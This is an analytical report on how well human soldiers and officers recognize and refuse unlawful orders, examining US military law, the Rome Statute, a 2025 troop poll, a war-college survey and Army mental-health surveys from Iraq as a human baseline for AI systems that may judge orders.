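# How well human soldiers and officers recognize unlawful orders

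## What it means to recognize an unlawful order, and how it is measured

An order is unlawful if carrying it out would break the law that binds the person who receives it. Armed forces punish disobedience because a force cannot fight if its members choose which orders to follow, but courts also punish soldiers who commit obvious crimes on command. In the United States, a court-martial, the military's criminal court, can sentence someone who willfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command to five years' confinement, or to death in wartime. Someone who carries out a plainly criminal order can go to prison for the crime itself. Franklin Rosenblatt, president of the National Institute of Military Justice, calls balancing these risks "daunting" in the foreword to The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a collection of legal texts for lawyers whom troops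 consult about doubtful orders.

The arrangement is fair only if soldiers can tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, and how well they do so is an empirical question. The answer also matters for AI systems that may judge orders, because nobody can call such a system good or bad at the task without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people at the same task.

### The presumption and the test

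Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial* (2019), the President's rulebook for American military trials, a soldier may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and disobeys it at his own risk. The inference does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. At trial, the military judge decides whether the order was lawful. A soldier's conscience, religion or philosophy does not excuse disobeying a lawful order. The 2024 edition keeps these rules.

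Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which The Orders Project reprints, soldiers may presume that orders are lawful and need not screen them for questionable points of legality. But they must refuse "clearly illegal" orders to violate the law of armed conflict (the rules that limit how war is fought). The Manual's two examples are firing on the shipwrecked and killing defenseless people who have submitted and are under effective control. The duty is narrower when the subordinate is not competent to evaluate whether a rule has been broken.

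A separate rule, Rule 916(d) of the Manual for Courts-Martial, applies to the soldier who obeyed. It makes obedience to orders a defense to any charge unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. The second condition is the manifest-unlawfulness test, and it makes no allowance for a soldier who is slower or more deferential than most. In his dissent in *United States v. Calley*, the appeal of the officer whom a court-martial had convicted over My Lai, Chief Judge Darden thought this test too strict for combat because it exposes to serious punishment people whose training inclines them not to challenge a superior. His objection depends on how many soldiers in that position would have known the order was unlawful, which trials seldom establish.

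An order is manifestly unlawful if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would plainly see that it is illegal, so obeying it is no defense. Lawyers often describe such an order as having a black flag flying over it, an image from an Israeli court's judgment on the Kafr Qasim killings of 1956.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, has a similar test with the opposite default. Under Article 33, a person who commits a crime on a superior's order is responsible unless all three conditions are met: he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The American rule allows the defense unless the accused knew the order was unlawful or its unlawfulness was obvious. Article 33 also treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as always manifestly unlawful.

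That paragraph is a poor guide to what soldiers can recognize. Fin-Jasper Langmack, writing in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, traces it to a bargain between states that wanted no such defense and states, chiefly the United States, that wanted a limited one. He points out that identifying some crimes against humanity takes detailed factual knowledge and legal assessment. One of them is severe deprivation of liberty "in violation of fundamental rules of international law", and an order to detain people may look ordinary to the guard who receives it. The Court's judges nevertheless held in *Al Hassan*, the first case in which they considered the defense, that an order to commit a war crime is always manifestly unlawful if the same conduct is also a crime against humanity. In such cases "manifestly unlawful" is a legal classification, so researchers cannot take it as evidence that the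 illegality was obvious to anyone at the scene.

Some orders are unlawful but not obviously so, which places them between lawful and manifestly unlawful orders. A soldier who refuses such an order commits no offense, provided that a judge later agrees it was unlawful. A soldier who obeys it has a defense only if he did not know it was unlawful, so knowing the law can leave him with less legal protection.

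### A duty to disobey, or only the loss of a defense

American lawyers disagree about whether these rules together create a duty to disobey. The argument became public in November 2025, when six members of Congress reminded troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. The Defense Secretary censured one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and a federal judge then blocked the censure (Rizzo, *Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*).

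Maurer (2026), a retired Army lawyer, takes the narrow view in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*. He finds that the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the statute that governs American troops, imposes a duty to obey lawful orders but no affirmative duty, backed by criminal punishment, to disobey unlawful ones. He also finds that it doesn't define "unlawful order". He accepts that the professional norm is strong, since Army doctrine tells soldiers that they must disobey an unlawful order. He wants Congress to turn the norm into law by adding "the duty to disobey unlawful orders" to the article that punishes dereliction of duty.

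On the other side, the Project On Government Oversight's fact sheet *Refusing Unlawful Orders* describes the law as "unequivocal" and places the obligation to refuse in the Code itself. But the provisions it cites establish only that obeying an unlawful order is no defense and that disobedience is an offense only when the command is lawful. They allow a soldier to refuse an unlawful order and make him liable for crimes he commits, but they do not make failure to refuse an offense. Ghiotto (2025) describes an obligation to disobey that is similar to the obligation to obey, and Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* treats refusal as part of the military's constitutional compact. Colangelo (2018), in *Duty to Disobey*, goes further for one class of orders, arguing that troops who fail to disobey an illegal nuclear strike order may face criminal and civil liability.

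Maurer seems to be right about the text of the statute, but the existing dereliction offense covers duties that arise from treaties, regulations and the customs of the service. A prosecutor could argue that the duty to refuse clearly illegal orders is one of them, and charge a soldier who obeyed such an order with neglecting that duty. If that argument were secure, Maurer's amendment would be largely unnecessary.

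The dispute hardly matters in a murder case, because the prosecutor charges murder. It matters when the order is unlawful, for instance because the superior lacked the authority to give it, but carrying it out is no separate crime for the subordinate. The dispute also limits the evidence, because without a settled offense of failing to disobey, courts examine obedience mainly when somebody committed a serious crime and a prosecutor chose to act. Maurer quotes the legal scholar Mark Osiel as saying that only the easiest cases, those with obvious atrocities, tend to reach trial.

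### Five steps that come apart

Take a soldier whose sergeant tells him to shoot the men in a shed. To deal with the order properly he has to get five things right:

1. *Knowing the rule.* The soldier has learned that killing prisoners is forbidden.
2. *Seeing the facts.* He realizes that the men in the shed are prisoners and not fighters in hiding.
3. *Recognizing illegality.* He puts rule and facts together and judges the order unlawful.
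4. *Refusing.* He does not carry it out, whether he says so openly or fires wide.
5. *Reporting.* He tells a superior, an investigator or the public.

International criminal law has different rules for failures at different steps. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake about the facts excuses a soldier if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. A mistake about the law excuses him much more rarely, for example under Article 33. A soldier who knew the facts and the law but obeyed under threat of imminent death or serious injury has to plead duress. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, similarly distinguishes "guidance" orders from "coercive" orders. Roughly, a soldier may obey because the order misleads him about what is happening or what is permitted, or because of the pressure behind it. Vallini also gives weight to instinctive obedience, in which a soldier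 may act before judging anything.

Training concentrates on the first step. In The Bulwark's *Why Mark Kelly's Case Matters*, a retired three-star general who oversaw the Army's initial training writes that every basic course teaches recruits to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. His examples range from stealing another platoon's paint to shooting captured enemies, and both are obviously unlawful. A recruit can learn this lesson perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a less clear-cut order is lawful, such as one given at night with half the facts missing.

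Official documents require more than knowledge of the law. *Brief Overview of the Law of War* (Ney, 2020), a memorandum by the Defense Department's top lawyer, lists refusing clearly illegal orders and reporting potential violations as separate duties. An Army task standard, reproduced in Army Study Guide's *Comply with the Law of War and the Geneva and Hague Conventions*, requires the soldier to identify violations, comply with the law and notify the authorities. Because all three are parts of a single task, a pass does not measure each one separately.

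A soldier can succeed at one step and fail at the next. He may recognize a crime and commit it anyway, out of fear or loyalty. The Project On Government Oversight notes that those who refuse face prosecution led by the same chain of command that gave the order. Another soldier may refuse because the act sickens him, without considering whether it is legal. A third may obey and go to an investigator a year later.

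In a hypothetical case, a commander gives 100 soldiers the same criminal order. Eighty recognize that it is unlawful, 40 refuse it, and 20 report it. Researchers could accurately say that 80, 40 or 20 percent of the soldiers did well, depending on whether they measured recognition, refusal or reporting. At least 40 soldiers recognized that the order was unlawful and still took part, and the number is higher if some of those who refused did so only out of disgust, without recognizing that it was unlawful. A researcher who used refusals to measure recognition would estimate it at half its true level. One who used the soldiers' judgments of legality to predict refusals would expect twice as many as there were.

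### Misses and false alarms

A soldier can mistake an unlawful order for a lawful one (a miss) or a lawful order for an unlawful one (a false alarm). In the invented example, there were 20 misses among the 100 soldiers. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the soldiers weren't given a lawful order to judge.

A study that uses only criminal orders cannot show how often soldiers wrongly reject lawful ones. A soldier who considered every order unlawful would get a perfect score, yet he would be useless in an army. Because most orders are lawful, even a modest tendency to over-refuse can mean that most of the orders a soldier refuses are lawful. Suppose, using invented figures, that one order in a thousand is unlawful, and that a soldier catches every unlawful order but wrongly rejects 5 percent of the lawful ones. Out of every thousand orders he refuses about 51, of which about 50 are lawful.

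The presumption of lawfulness deliberately accepts some misses on doubtful orders in return for few false alarms, and it stops applying only when an order is patently illegal. AlterNet's *Top Joint Chiefs lawyer gives guidance on how to respond* (2025) relays similar advice from Maurer, that soldiers should disobey and report an order if they are confident it is unlawful. The more confidence a soldier requires before disobeying, the fewer false alarms he will raise and the more unlawful orders he will miss. In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Shulkitas (2026) regards both a force that will execute any order and a force that is quick to refuse as dangerous.

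*United States v. New* is a false alarm from the courts. An American soldier challenged orders to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia. The military judge ruled that the mission and the uniform changes were lawful and kept the soldier's evidence to the contrary from the panel that served as jury, which convicted him. He learned the legal answer after he had acted. Military Law Task Force's *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025), a guide from lawyers who advise service members, says the only way to find out whether an order is lawful is to obey or refuse and see what a court decides. Researchers who want to score soldiers' judgments have the same difficulty. They can score judgments about killing prisoners against an agreed answer, but there may be no such answer for years for orders in the middle class, so a "miss" may mean only that the soldier disagreed with the lawyer who marked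 the test.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

Five kinds of evidence bear on how soldiers respond to unlawful orders, and none is best for every step. In the ranking below, evidence that observes the step directly comes first.

| Step | Strongest evidence | Weaker evidence, in descending order |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rule | Knowledge tests | Testimony |
| Seeing the facts | Court records | Testimony |
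| Recognizing illegality | Knowledge tests that present orders without labels | Testimony, court records, stated intentions |
| Refusing | Experiments for rates, court records for real crimes | Testimony, stated intentions |
| Reporting | Court records | Testimony, stated intentions |

Knowledge tests are the best measure of recognition only when the soldier has to classify the order himself. Even then, the examiner supplies the facts, so the test skips the second step, and the soldier takes it in a quiet room. Only experiments can produce a refusal rate under controlled pressure, although the experimenter has to substitute something milder for a real atrocity. Experiments measure recognition only if the experimenter also asks participants what they thought of the order.

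Court records concern real orders, and investigators can often reconstruct what a soldier saw and did. The records are weaker evidence of whether he recognized the order as unlawful, since a defendant who pleads superior orders has a strong motive to say that he noticed nothing wrong. They also can't show how often soldiers recognize unlawful orders, because nobody knows how many similar orders never reached a court. Testimony outside court is often the only source for what a soldier thought at the time, but it comes from people who chose to speak, sometimes decades later, and they may remember vague unease as a judgment that the order was unlawful.

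This report treats stated intentions as weak evidence throughout. A survey of more than 700 American paratroopers in the late 1970s, which Maurer cites, shows one reason. The soldiers most committed to the military as an institution were the most likely to endorse compliance with legal orders, even immoral ones, but did not endorse compliance with definitely illegal orders such as taking part in war crimes. Respondents were told which orders were illegal, so their answers measure willingness to refuse such orders rather than ability to recognize them.

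Maurer wrote in January 2026 that no study or survey had examined what leads service members without legal training to judge an order lawful or unlawful. From his own service, he suspects that they are influenced by the rank of the person giving the order, how routine the task is, and how much they trust the superior's judgment. A study could test this by giving soldiers a mix of unlabeled lawful and unlawful orders, varying rank, routine and trust, and recording whether they judge each order lawful before asking what they would do.

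## The 2025 survey of American troops on disobeying orders

In June 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty American troops about disobeying orders. The poll asked troops to describe an unlawful order in their own words, whereas the paratrooper survey of the 1970s told soldiers which orders were illegal. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who directs the university's Human Security Lab, and Geraldine Santoso, a doctoral student, published the results in The Conversation that August. They concluded that many service members understand the difference between legal and illegal orders and know when to disobey. In a November news item, UMass Amherst (2025) reported that 80 percent of the troops "understand their moral and legal duty" to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law, even under orders to violate them.

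### Where the 80 percent comes from

The 80 percent figure seems to come from subtraction. In the poll, which ran from 13 to 30 June, 9 percent of respondents said they would "obey any order", 9 percent did not know and 2 percent had no comment, which leaves 80 percent. Carpenter and Santoso report no question on which 80 percent gave the same answer.

About 25 percent of the troops mentioned a duty to disobey orders that were "obviously wrong", "obviously criminal" or "obviously unconstitutional", and 8 percent wrote about immoral orders. Just over 40 percent gave specific examples of unlawful orders. Without prompting, 26 percent named harming civilians, and another 15 percent named other violations, such as torturing prisoners or harming American troops. Together with the 20 percent who would obey any order, did not know or would not comment, these groups add up to about 94 percent. The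 lab therefore probably sorted the answers to one open question into all of these groups, and the 80 percent are probably everyone who wrote more than "I'd obey" or "I don't know".

Their answers vary in how much knowledge they show. A soldier who writes that he would disobey an "obviously criminal" order has repeated the legal test but may not be able to apply it. One who writes "harming civilians" has named something the law forbids, which is evidence that he knows the rule. About 41 percent of the sample did that. The share who know such rules must be higher, since a soldier may know that torture is a crime but not think of it when faced with an empty text box. But none of these respondents had to decide whether a particular order was lawful, so the 80 percent figure doesn't measure how well soldiers recognize unlawful orders.

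It may also include some false alarms. One respondent would disobey an order for "use of the military to carry out deportations", though some uses of troops to support deportations could well be lawful. More respondents mentioned international law than American law as their standard, and a few expected American law to change. One wrote, "The new laws will allow it." A court-martial would judge a soldier's refusal under American law, which includes the treaties the country has joined but may not match the soldier's idea of international law.

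It is unclear how well the 818 respondents represent the force. The article describes its results as preliminary and does not say how the lab recruited respondents, whether it weighted their answers to match the force by rank or service, or exactly how it worded the questions. An updated version published in Asia Times in November 2025 repeats the figures without adding these details. A simple random sample of 818 people would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, but if the respondents volunteered, they may differ from other troops in ways that the margin of error does not measure. The poll also coincided with the deployment of National Guard and active-duty troops to Los Angeles, which probably put domestic orders on many respondents' minds.

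### Fewer would refuse specific crimes

Carpenter and Santoso report that between a third and a half of the troops would refuse an order to kill civilians by shooting or starvation, torture prisoners or use a nuclear bomb against a city. They acknowledge that this is lower than the share who recognized a general duty to disobey, and attribute the gap to training in obedience, social pressure and the little instruction most troops get in the laws of war.

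The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), a news summary of the lab's topline report, describes a question about which actions troops would consider so obviously unlawful that they would have no choice but to disobey. It gives these figures:

| Action | Share calling it obviously unlawful |
|---|---|
| Shooting unarmed civilians | 45% |
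| Starving a civilian population | 43% |
| Detaining people in inhumane conditions | 38% |
| Torturing prisoners | 37% |
| Firebombing a city | 35% |
| Indefinite detention | 35% |
| Forced deportation to a third country | 34% |
| Forced deportation without due process | 27% |

If the "third to a half" comes from this question, as the matching figures suggest, it does not separate recognizing an unlawful order from being willing to refuse it. A soldier who did not choose torture may have thought it lawful, which would be a miss. He may also have thought it unlawful but open to argument, or known it was a crime and expected to go along with it. Since 55 percent did not choose shooting unarmed civilians, the miss rate for that item is at most 55 percent and could be far lower. The words "selected" and "chose" in the summary suggest that respondents ticked items on a list, and people usually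 tick fewer items than they would agree to if asked about each one.

Even so, 45 percent is very low for an order to shoot unarmed civilians. Killing defenseless people is about the clearest example of a manifestly unlawful order, and if the legal test describes ordinary people correctly, nearly everyone should have chosen it. It seems more likely that the question failed to measure whether American troops can recognize such an order than that most of them cannot, because harming civilians was also the example they gave most often when nobody had suggested one.

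The figures are also oddly close together. Firebombing a city and indefinite detention each got 35 percent, although the law of armed conflict allows a force to hold prisoners of war until active hostilities end. Troops judging each item by the law should have distinguished the two more clearly. Possibly about a third of respondents ticked almost everything and many of the rest ticked almost nothing, but checking this would require individual answers, not just the published percentages. OpenVoiceNews describes all the scenarios as illegal, so the list cannot be used to measure how often troops mistake lawful orders for unlawful ones.

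Some troops said they would resist an unlawful order by confronting their superiors. Others said they would ask questions, create diversions, go absent without leave or fall "violently ill". Most of these count as refusal, though a soldier who only asks questions may still obey. Soldiers also answered the poll separately, whereas people rarely receive such orders alone. The Conversation's article cites research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead on real cases, in which some soldiers' disobedience made it easier for others to disobey. A unit might therefore refuse more or less often than its members' separate answers suggest.

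### What the two experiments changed

The poll also contained two experiments. In one, the lab varied the order of the questions. When asked this question first, 69 percent of troops said they would follow an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. The figure was 56 percent among troops who first had to think and write about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. In the other experiment, reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their willingness to disobey an order to do so by 8 points. The article does not give the two percentages being compared.

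If the lab split its sample in half each time, chance could easily produce differences of up to about 7 points. The 13-point drop is well above that. The 8-point rise is only just above it, and could be noise if the groups were smaller.

Carpenter and Santoso interpret the results as showing that thinking about the law makes a difference. On this view, many soldiers know the rule but do not think of it when they hear an order unless they are prompted. Reminding troops of the rules before an operation would then help, and it costs much less than sending them on another course. The 69 percent would also be the more realistic figure, since an officer who gives a criminal order is unlikely to first ask his men to reflect on their duty to disobey.

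But the questions may have influenced the answers. A respondent who has just written about refusing illegal orders can guess why the next question is about bombing a city, and may not want to contradict himself. The reminder that shooting civilians is illegal is a more direct influence, because he no longer has to recognize that himself. Someone who changed his answer may have remembered the rule, just learned it, or given the answer he thought was expected.

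Adding lawful orders could separate these explanations. For example, the lab could have asked about an unpleasant but lawful order to attack an arms depot, where the attack was likely to kill a few civilians but the deaths would be proportionate to the military gain. If prompts bring legal knowledge to mind, they should increase refusals of the unlawful orders but have little effect on refusals of the lawful one. If they mainly signal which answer the researchers want, they should increase refusals of both, and the extra refusals of the lawful order would be false alarms. Asking the main question a week after the prompt would also show whether the effect lasts.

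Both explanations could be partly true, but neither explains most of the obedience in the poll. If troops were willing to shoot civilians mainly because they did not know it was illegal, telling them so should have changed the minds of far more than 8 percent of them. Some may have skimmed the reminder. The rest presumably had other reasons, such as loyalty, fear of punishment or an imagined situation in which the shooting seemed justified.

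Respondents could imagine very different situations when answering the nuclear question. The Defense Department's position, in its Law of War Manual, is that no general rule forbids nuclear weapons, although deliberately attacking civilians is unlawful with any weapon. A respondent who pictures military targets in the city is therefore answering a different legal question from one who pictures only homes. Another survey by the same lab, run with the polling company YouGov from 9 to 23 June, gives some idea of what people had in mind. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 44 percent of 750 veterans and active-duty personnel said they would comply with an order to take part in a nuclear bombing of a civilian city, 42 percent said they would refuse, and 14 percent chose "other". Some who chose "other" said their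 answer depended on whether an enemy had used nuclear weapons first, or on whether they trusted the president's motives.

The 44 percent is well below both figures from the active-duty poll. Veterans may answer differently from serving troops, and an "other" option draws in people who would otherwise have had to choose. The two surveys are not enough to tell which of these mattered. They may not be fully independent, since the accounts of both quote a respondent who would become "violently ill". In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter calls what troops would really do "a murkier question" than whether they recognize the duty to disobey.

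A later experiment suggests that the source of a reminder matters. Oberfield (2026), in *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*, tested how American service members respond to a president who undermines democracy. Some remained committed to following orders and others were open to disobeying. A pro-democracy message from a bipartisan Congress made respondents more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but a similar message from military leaders had no effect. If troops simply gave whatever answer they thought a survey wanted, both messages should have worked. Perhaps respondents saw Congress as a better authority on what the law requires, or thought its backing would protect them if they refused. Oberfield studied threats to democracy, so his result may not apply to an order to shoot prisoners.

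### Senior officers and lawful orders

The Human Security Lab asked about orders it considered unlawful, while Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* reports a survey about lawful orders that officers find immoral or unwise. Between August 2020 and May 2021, 221 officers at three of the five American war colleges, which train future generals and admirals, answered an anonymous online questionnaire. They were lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents, with about 20 years of service, and roughly 74 percent came from the Army. Only 18.4 percent of the students invited took part, and officers with strong views on dissent may have been more likely to reply.

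Just over 87 percent agreed that senior officers can, in some circumstances, disobey a lawful but immoral or unwise civilian order and still be loyal to a higher good. Far fewer officers expected to do so themselves. About a third thought they had a moral obligation to disobey and resign publicly in such cases, and roughly 15 percent were inclined to disobey as a last resort and then resign publicly or wait to be fired. About 35 percent supported "slow-rolling" an immoral order, which means delaying it until little happens. Slow-rolling is also a way of refusing, so the 15 percent figure understates how many would refuse.

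The order and wording of the questions may also have affected the 87 percent figure. It appears to come from the last of 29 questions, which officers reached after sixteen scenarios, most of them about civilian leaders who had ignored or excluded military advice. The question began by quoting General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in favor of "disciplined disobedience". If one earlier question could move the nuclear answers by 13 points, the scenarios and the quotation could easily have moved the officers' answers too.

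Some troops probably do believe they should disobey lawful but unethical orders, even if the survey's percentage is too high. *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, a law review article that draws on six months of fieldwork at a military college, describes an influential view of the profession in which officers should disobey such orders and can cite the Constitution as their reason. Shulkitas points out that military doctrine requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but has no comparable rule for lawful orders that trouble them.

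None of this measures recognition of unlawful orders. An officer who disobeys an order that he accepts is lawful has judged the order correctly and refused it on other grounds, so his refusal is neither a miss nor a false alarm.

Officers were told to assume that every scenario in the survey was lawful, including one in which civilian leaders broaden the definition of a combatant so that troops can kill the families of suspected terrorists. About 52 percent of officers said they were likely or very likely to resign over it. The law of armed conflict protects civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and being related to a suspect does not count as taking part. Some of the officers who said they would likely resign may have recognized the order as unlawful despite the instruction, and the results do not distinguish them from officers who thought it lawful but wrong.

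## The US Army's surveys in Iraq and Afghanistan, and what combat does to judgment

The troops in the 2025 poll answered questions about hypothetical orders. In 2006 an Army team asked troops serving in the Iraq war how they thought civilians should be treated and what they had done to them. It was the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, part of a series that had assessed the forces in Iraq since 2003, mainly for stress, depression and morale. The commander in Iraq asked this team to add questions about battlefield ethics. Between 28 August and 3 October, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines filled in its anonymous questionnaire. The Pentagon released the report, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), in May 2007.

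Officials told the Associated Press that the team had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat rather than a representative sample of the troops in Iraq, so its percentages are probably worse than they would have been for the whole force. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has since used these percentages to argue that machines could treat civilians better than soldiers do, so it matters exactly what the team asked.

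### What the troops said in 2006

Human Rights First, an advocacy group, listed how many troops agreed with six of the statements:

| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it will save the life of a soldier or Marine | 41% | 44% |
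| Torture should be allowed to gather information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |
| I would risk my own safety to help a noncombatant in danger | 25% | 24% |
| I would report a fellow soldier or Marine for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |

Troops answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so the 53 percent of soldiers who did not agree that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect probably include some who were neutral. Others may have objected to the word "all". The 17 percent who would treat every noncombatant as an insurgent are harder to explain away, because the law of armed conflict requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from fighters.

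News outlets reported the torture answers differently, partly because there were two questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Third of troops would back torture for key data* (2007) gave both results for soldiers: more than a third would back torture to gather information, and four in ten would back it to save a comrade. RFE/RL merged the questions and put the share condoning torture at "nearly one-third", lower than any of the four torture figures in the table.

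Both statements are about what the rules should allow, and a soldier who wants torture permitted may know that it is a crime. Maureen Byrnes, the executive director of Human Rights First, took the results as evidence of "continuing confusion" about the rules and blamed senior civilian leaders for signaling that harsh interrogation was acceptable. She may have been right about the confusion, but these answers don't show whether soldiers knew the law.

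The figures for reporting a comrade are less certain. Human Rights First says 55 percent of soldiers were willing to report a killing or injury, and the Associated Press also reported a little more than half. But in a Lancet study, *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) count 581 of the same 1,320 soldiers, or 44 percent. Blank answers could explain the difference. If about a fifth of the soldiers skipped the question, 581 would be 55 percent of those who answered and 44 percent of everyone. Either way, the Inquirer overstated the result when it wrote that half the soldiers and two-thirds of the Marines "said they would not report" a team member for mistreating a civilian, because some of them had probably just declined to say that they would.

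About 10 percent of the troops admitted mistreating noncombatants. Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the military's own news account, explains that this meant stealing from them, damaging or destroying their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them. This figure doesn't fit the later count by Warner and colleagues either, which found that 13 percent of soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily and 6 percent had hit or kicked someone. The share who did any of these things can't be smaller than the share who damaged property. The 10 percent covers Marines too, but the numbers would match only if hardly any Marines had admitted anything. The true share was therefore probably higher than the reported 10 percent.

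Major General Gale Pollock, then the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that good leadership kept troops from acting on their angry thoughts. "They're not torturing the people," she said. The published questions about conduct do not cover torture, so they provide no evidence for her claim. At least one in ten of the troops had committed less serious misconduct, whether out of anger or for some other reason.

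The next survey's report, U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), gives 2006 figures that its analysts adjusted to describe male junior enlisted soldiers nine months into a tour. Of these soldiers, 80 percent said they had received training in the ethical treatment of noncombatants, 77 percent called it adequate, and 86 percent said it had made clear how they should behave. Yet 30 percent reported facing ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. The last two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so roughly 15 percent or more must have found the training clear and still been unsure how to respond in Iraq.

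A soldier can easily give both answers, because he can know a clear rule about civilians and still not know who is a civilian. In *The Importance of Combat Ethics Training*, Clark (2009), a Marine major who had served two combat tours in Iraq, illustrates this with an invented patrol. A squad approaches a village where families have gone up to the rooftops to look, and then a drone shows men with rocket launchers moving among them. The squad leader knows that he must not shoot civilians, but he has to tell them from the fighters while rockets are landing in front of his men.

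### The same questions in 2007

The fifth team put the questions to 2,195 soldiers in Iraq in 2007. U.S. Army Medical Command published these comparisons, again adjusted to male junior enlisted soldiers nine months into a tour:

| Answer | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 5.3% | 6.1% |
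| Unit members "modify" the rules of engagement | 10.0% | 7.4% |
| Unit members "ignore" the rules of engagement | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Would report injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45.5% | 41.2% |
| Would report stealing from a noncombatant | 38.9% | 34.8% |
| Would report mistreating a noncombatant | 37.1% | 34.3% |

Most of these changes could be chance. The exceptions are the drop in "modifying" the rules of engagement and the lower willingness to report killing or stealing. The share who called their ethics training adequate also rose, from 77 to 80 percent. Soldiers were slightly less willing to turn in a comrade who had killed a civilian, and the report suggests this was because unit morale had gone up a good deal and reporting a comrade goes against the bonds that form during a deployment.

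The fifth team also asked the attitude questions again, but its report focuses on behavior because research shows only a weak link between attitudes and what people do. The report gives no new figures on torture. A sister team gave an almost identical questionnaire to 699 soldiers in Afghanistan, but its main findings do not include ethics.

The later Afghanistan reports seem to have dropped the subject. Neither the contents nor the key findings of U.S. Army Medical Command's *Joint Mental Health Advisory Team 7 (J-MHAT 7)* (2011) or *Mental Health Advisory Team 9 (MHAT 9)* (2013) mention unethical conduct or reporting. This is unfortunate because the soldiers surveyed in 2010 reported more combat than those in any earlier survey in Iraq or Afghanistan, and would have been the best group for studying how heavy fighting affects conduct.

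### Lifton's atrocity-producing situation

Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who worked with Vietnam veterans, argued that some conditions of war, which he called an "atrocity-producing situation", lead ordinary soldiers to commit atrocities readily. My Lai was his main example. In his account, mines and snipers kill soldiers' friends, but the soldiers rarely see the enemy and have nobody to shoot back at. Their grief turns into anger. Meanwhile the rules loosen, for instance when commanders declare an area hostile or reward high body counts. Eventually the group approves of killing villagers, as revenge or as the only fighting available, and it becomes unusual for a soldier to hold back.

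A soldier who comes to see every villager as an enemy has no reason to think that an order to shoot villagers is unlawful.

The surveys fit the early part of the sequence well. According to the military textbook *Combat and Operational Behavioral Health*, the enemy in Iraq had changed from a visible fighting force to a "largely unseen" guerrilla force by the third anniversary of the invasion. In 2006, 62 percent of soldiers and 66 percent of Marines knew someone who had been seriously injured or killed, or had a casualty on their own team.

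In the 2007 analysis, the insults, property damage and blows that soldiers admitted to rose over the first nine or ten months of a tour. Soldiers who had been in Iraq longer had also seen more combat, and the rise over time disappeared once the analysts accounted for combat. For insults, any one of nine kinds of experience could account for the trend. These include a bomb exploding nearby, sniper fire, and seeing dead or seriously injured Americans, roughly as Lifton's theory would predict. But they also include shooting at the enemy, so experiences with an unseen enemy were not the only ones that mattered.

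Pollock also said that soldiers with high levels of anger or combat, or with signs of a mental health problem, were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with little anger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) tested whether unethical conduct is the same thing as aggression. It found a standardized coefficient of 0.30 for aggression, so a soldier one standard deviation above average in aggression would be expected to score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on unethical conduct. This moderate link is too weak for the two to be the same thing.

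The surveys fit Lifton's account less well on loosened rules. In his account, abuse follows when the rules loosen, and some soldiers did say that their unit modified or ignored the rules of engagement. But one of the nine experiences associated with insults was being under threat and unable to respond because of those rules, which soldiers felt were too tight. Strict rules may have made them angrier, or the soldiers held back by the rules may have been in the most dangerous places.

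None of the published questions was about whether comrades or leaders approved of mistreating civilians, so the surveys provide little evidence about group approval. Low willingness to report mistreatment could be a sign of it, but a soldier may disapprove strongly and still say nothing. The conduct in the surveys is also much milder than a massacre, and the reasons a tired soldier kicks a civilian may not explain why a platoon kills the people of a village.

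Even where the links fit the theory, they don't show what caused what. Combat may make soldiers abusive, but aggressive soldiers may also get into more combat, or units that abuse civilians may provoke more attacks. Guilt over misconduct could cause mental health problems. Soldiers who are frank about their symptoms on an anonymous form may also be frank about their misconduct, while others hide both. The analysis over the months of a tour doesn't settle this, because it compares different soldiers at different points instead of following the same soldiers over time.

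Shay (2022), in *No Sugar Coating*, notes that a 2009 Army manual recognizes combat stress as a cause of "misconduct stress behaviors", including violent crimes.

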